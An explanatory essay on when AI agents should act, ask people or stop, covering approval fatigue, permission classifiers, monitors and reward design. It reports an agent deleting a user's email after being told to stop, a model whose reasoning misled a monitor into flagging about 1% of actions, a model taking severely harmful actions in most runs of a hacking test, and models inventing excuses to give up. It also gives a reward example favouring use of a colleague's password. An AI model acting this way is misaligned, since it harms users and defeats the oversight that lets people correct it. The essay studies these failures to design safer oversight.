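| Trial | Gain | Chance of failure | Loss | Try | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot enters an aisle that a pallet may block | 3 | 20% | 2 | 2 | −2.6 | try |
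| Robot takes the route past the dock | 500 | 1% | 10,000 | 395 | 490 | ask |
| Software agent merges records, which may send wrong invoices | 60 | 10% | 3,000 | −246 | 49 | ask |
| Software agent deletes old log files | 2 | 1% | 1,000 | −8 | −3 | leave it |

The blocked aisle is the likeliest failure and needs the least care, because the robot can simply turn round.

The calculation covers a single trial, but the risk accumulates over repeated trials. Trying 100 routes with a 1% risk each would give the robot a 63% chance of wrecking itself. Injuries to people don't belong in this calculation, because no amount of time saved should outweigh them.

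The result depends on the agent's own estimate of $p$. If the software agent put the risk of wrong invoices at 0.1% instead of 10%, it would merge the records without asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a similar threshold for models that can defer to a stronger model, and finds that the threshold's success depends on how well the weaker model's confidence matches its results.

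Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search old records before asking. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the next search has only a 10% chance, so asking becomes more attractive. They also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply.

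### Asking a person

The robot should ask someone who runs the loading bay, and the software agent should ask a clerk who has used the order system for years. A manager who has never opened the system can approve a merge but cannot tell whether the merge will send invoices.

Even competent people become poor reviewers when they must answer many permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

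If a reviewer catches only a share $d$ of the bad trials, asking prevents an expected loss of $dpL$ instead of $pL$. For the route past the dock, $pL$ is 100 minutes. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad trials saves 13.6 minutes on average, and one who catches 5% saves 5 minutes, the same time the question takes.

People did better in a shorter test with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve or block each action blocked 60% of the seven. When an automated check passed some actions and referred the rest to them, people blocked 54%. Those who set their own rules in advance blocked only 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant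 asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

Unlike a human reviewer, an automated one does not get tired. Anthropic reported that its own classifier blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands that testers saw in its experiment. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because the classifier did not check file edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

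Another remedy is to ask users to approve fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people read the plans, though plans may simply need more correction. Timing also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks at calculated points during a task with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

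An agent should not rely only on its own judgement to decide when to ask a question. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a fact about a person made an otherwise ordinary confirmation harmful. When researchers asked the agents whether to stop, the agents said yes in 29% to 45% of harmful cases if the fact was on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by just 5 to 12 percentage points.

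In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the developer labels each type of action in advance as never, always, or sometimes irreversible. Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, go ahead, and those that always are, such as uploading a file, need a person's approval. For those that sometimes are, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether approval is needed. In the order system, reading customer records would need no approval, and merging would need only a snapshot and one approved plan. The clerk would approve the queued emails once a day. Salerno and colleagues add that a request for approval should make clear whether the action is reversible, and that a system should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

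### When the model stops fitting

Each time the robot brakes, it can compare the distance it needed with the distance it predicted. If several stops in a row are longer than predicted, the floor is probably wet. The robot should then test its brakes at walking pace, well away from the dock, and return to its old route only if the floor along that route is still dry. The designer should also choose safe stopping places in advance, because a robot that stops in front of a fire exit creates a new danger.

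For the software agent, the warning could be that merging two records changes forty records, or that a customer it believed was fictitious replies to a message. The agent should then stop making changes, only read what its task allows, and report what it found. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) likewise recommends running read-only commands before making any change, because the system may not behave as its documentation describes.

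A separate program should be able to trigger this response because, as the incidents show, an agent that explains away the evidence will not stop itself. For example, a program that compares the number of changed records with the number in the plan can block further changes without consulting the agent. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

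Monitors can also be misled. In the most serious incident, a monitor that read both the model's reasoning and its actions would have flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When it read only the actions, it flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor probably succeeded only because the model had written that it was causing harm. It therefore makes sense to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

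Written instructions are a weak safeguard on their own. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which a model ignored an instruction, and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting her email without confirming and continued after she told it to stop.

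### Drives to leave out

A novelty bonus can help the robot explore in the simulator, but the designer should leave it out in the loading bay, where it could lead the robot to approach the dock edge. The designer should also avoid rewarding the robot there for predictable surroundings, which could lead it to shut people out, or for time in operation, which could lead it to avoid its off switch. The designer should not reward the software agent for gaining influence or access as such, because that would give it a reason to collect passwords.

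An ordinary reward for finishing the task can have a similar effect. Suppose the merge needs a permission the agent lacks, and the training program gives 1 point if the duplicates are gone and 0 otherwise. If using a colleague's password has a 5% chance of success, it is worth 0.05 points on average, more than the 0 points the agent gets for stopping and reporting the problem.

Anthropic now trains models on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, partly because weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. The final training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version of the model trained on a broader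 set of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The obstacles have to be real, because rewarding a model for stopping also gives it an incentive to invent excuses. Of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 19% involved a made-up reason to give up. Training therefore also needs similar tasks that the model can solve, with no reward for stopping.

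### What caution costs

Caution slows learning. To be 95% confident that the robot fails on fewer than 1% of trips, its designer needs about 300 trips without a failure. If the robot drives them at walking pace and loses 2 minutes on each, it spends 600 extra minutes showing that a route is safe when the route saves only 500 minutes. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trips. A permanent barrier along the dock would probably cost less than the trips needed to show that the robot is safe without one.

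Too many approval requests also weaken the protection they are meant to provide. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, and contrasts a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a closed environment cut requests by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if the environment is correctly configured.

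A closed environment can also be too strict. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of restrictions that did not fit the work, such as ones that blocked legitimate tests. The software then offered to run the blocked command outside the environment, and repeated offers led people to switch the protection off. In Anthropic's coding agent, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

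As users gain experience, they tend to rely more on automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way can work for merges that a snapshot can reverse, but an interruption can't recall an email that has already been sent.

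Avoiding difficult tests also leaves weaknesses undiscovered. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the models acted this way only when they believed something about the situation was fake, and in this test they were right. The warehouse can test its robot for weaknesses in the same way by wetting the floor on a Sunday and making the robot brake with the barrier in place.
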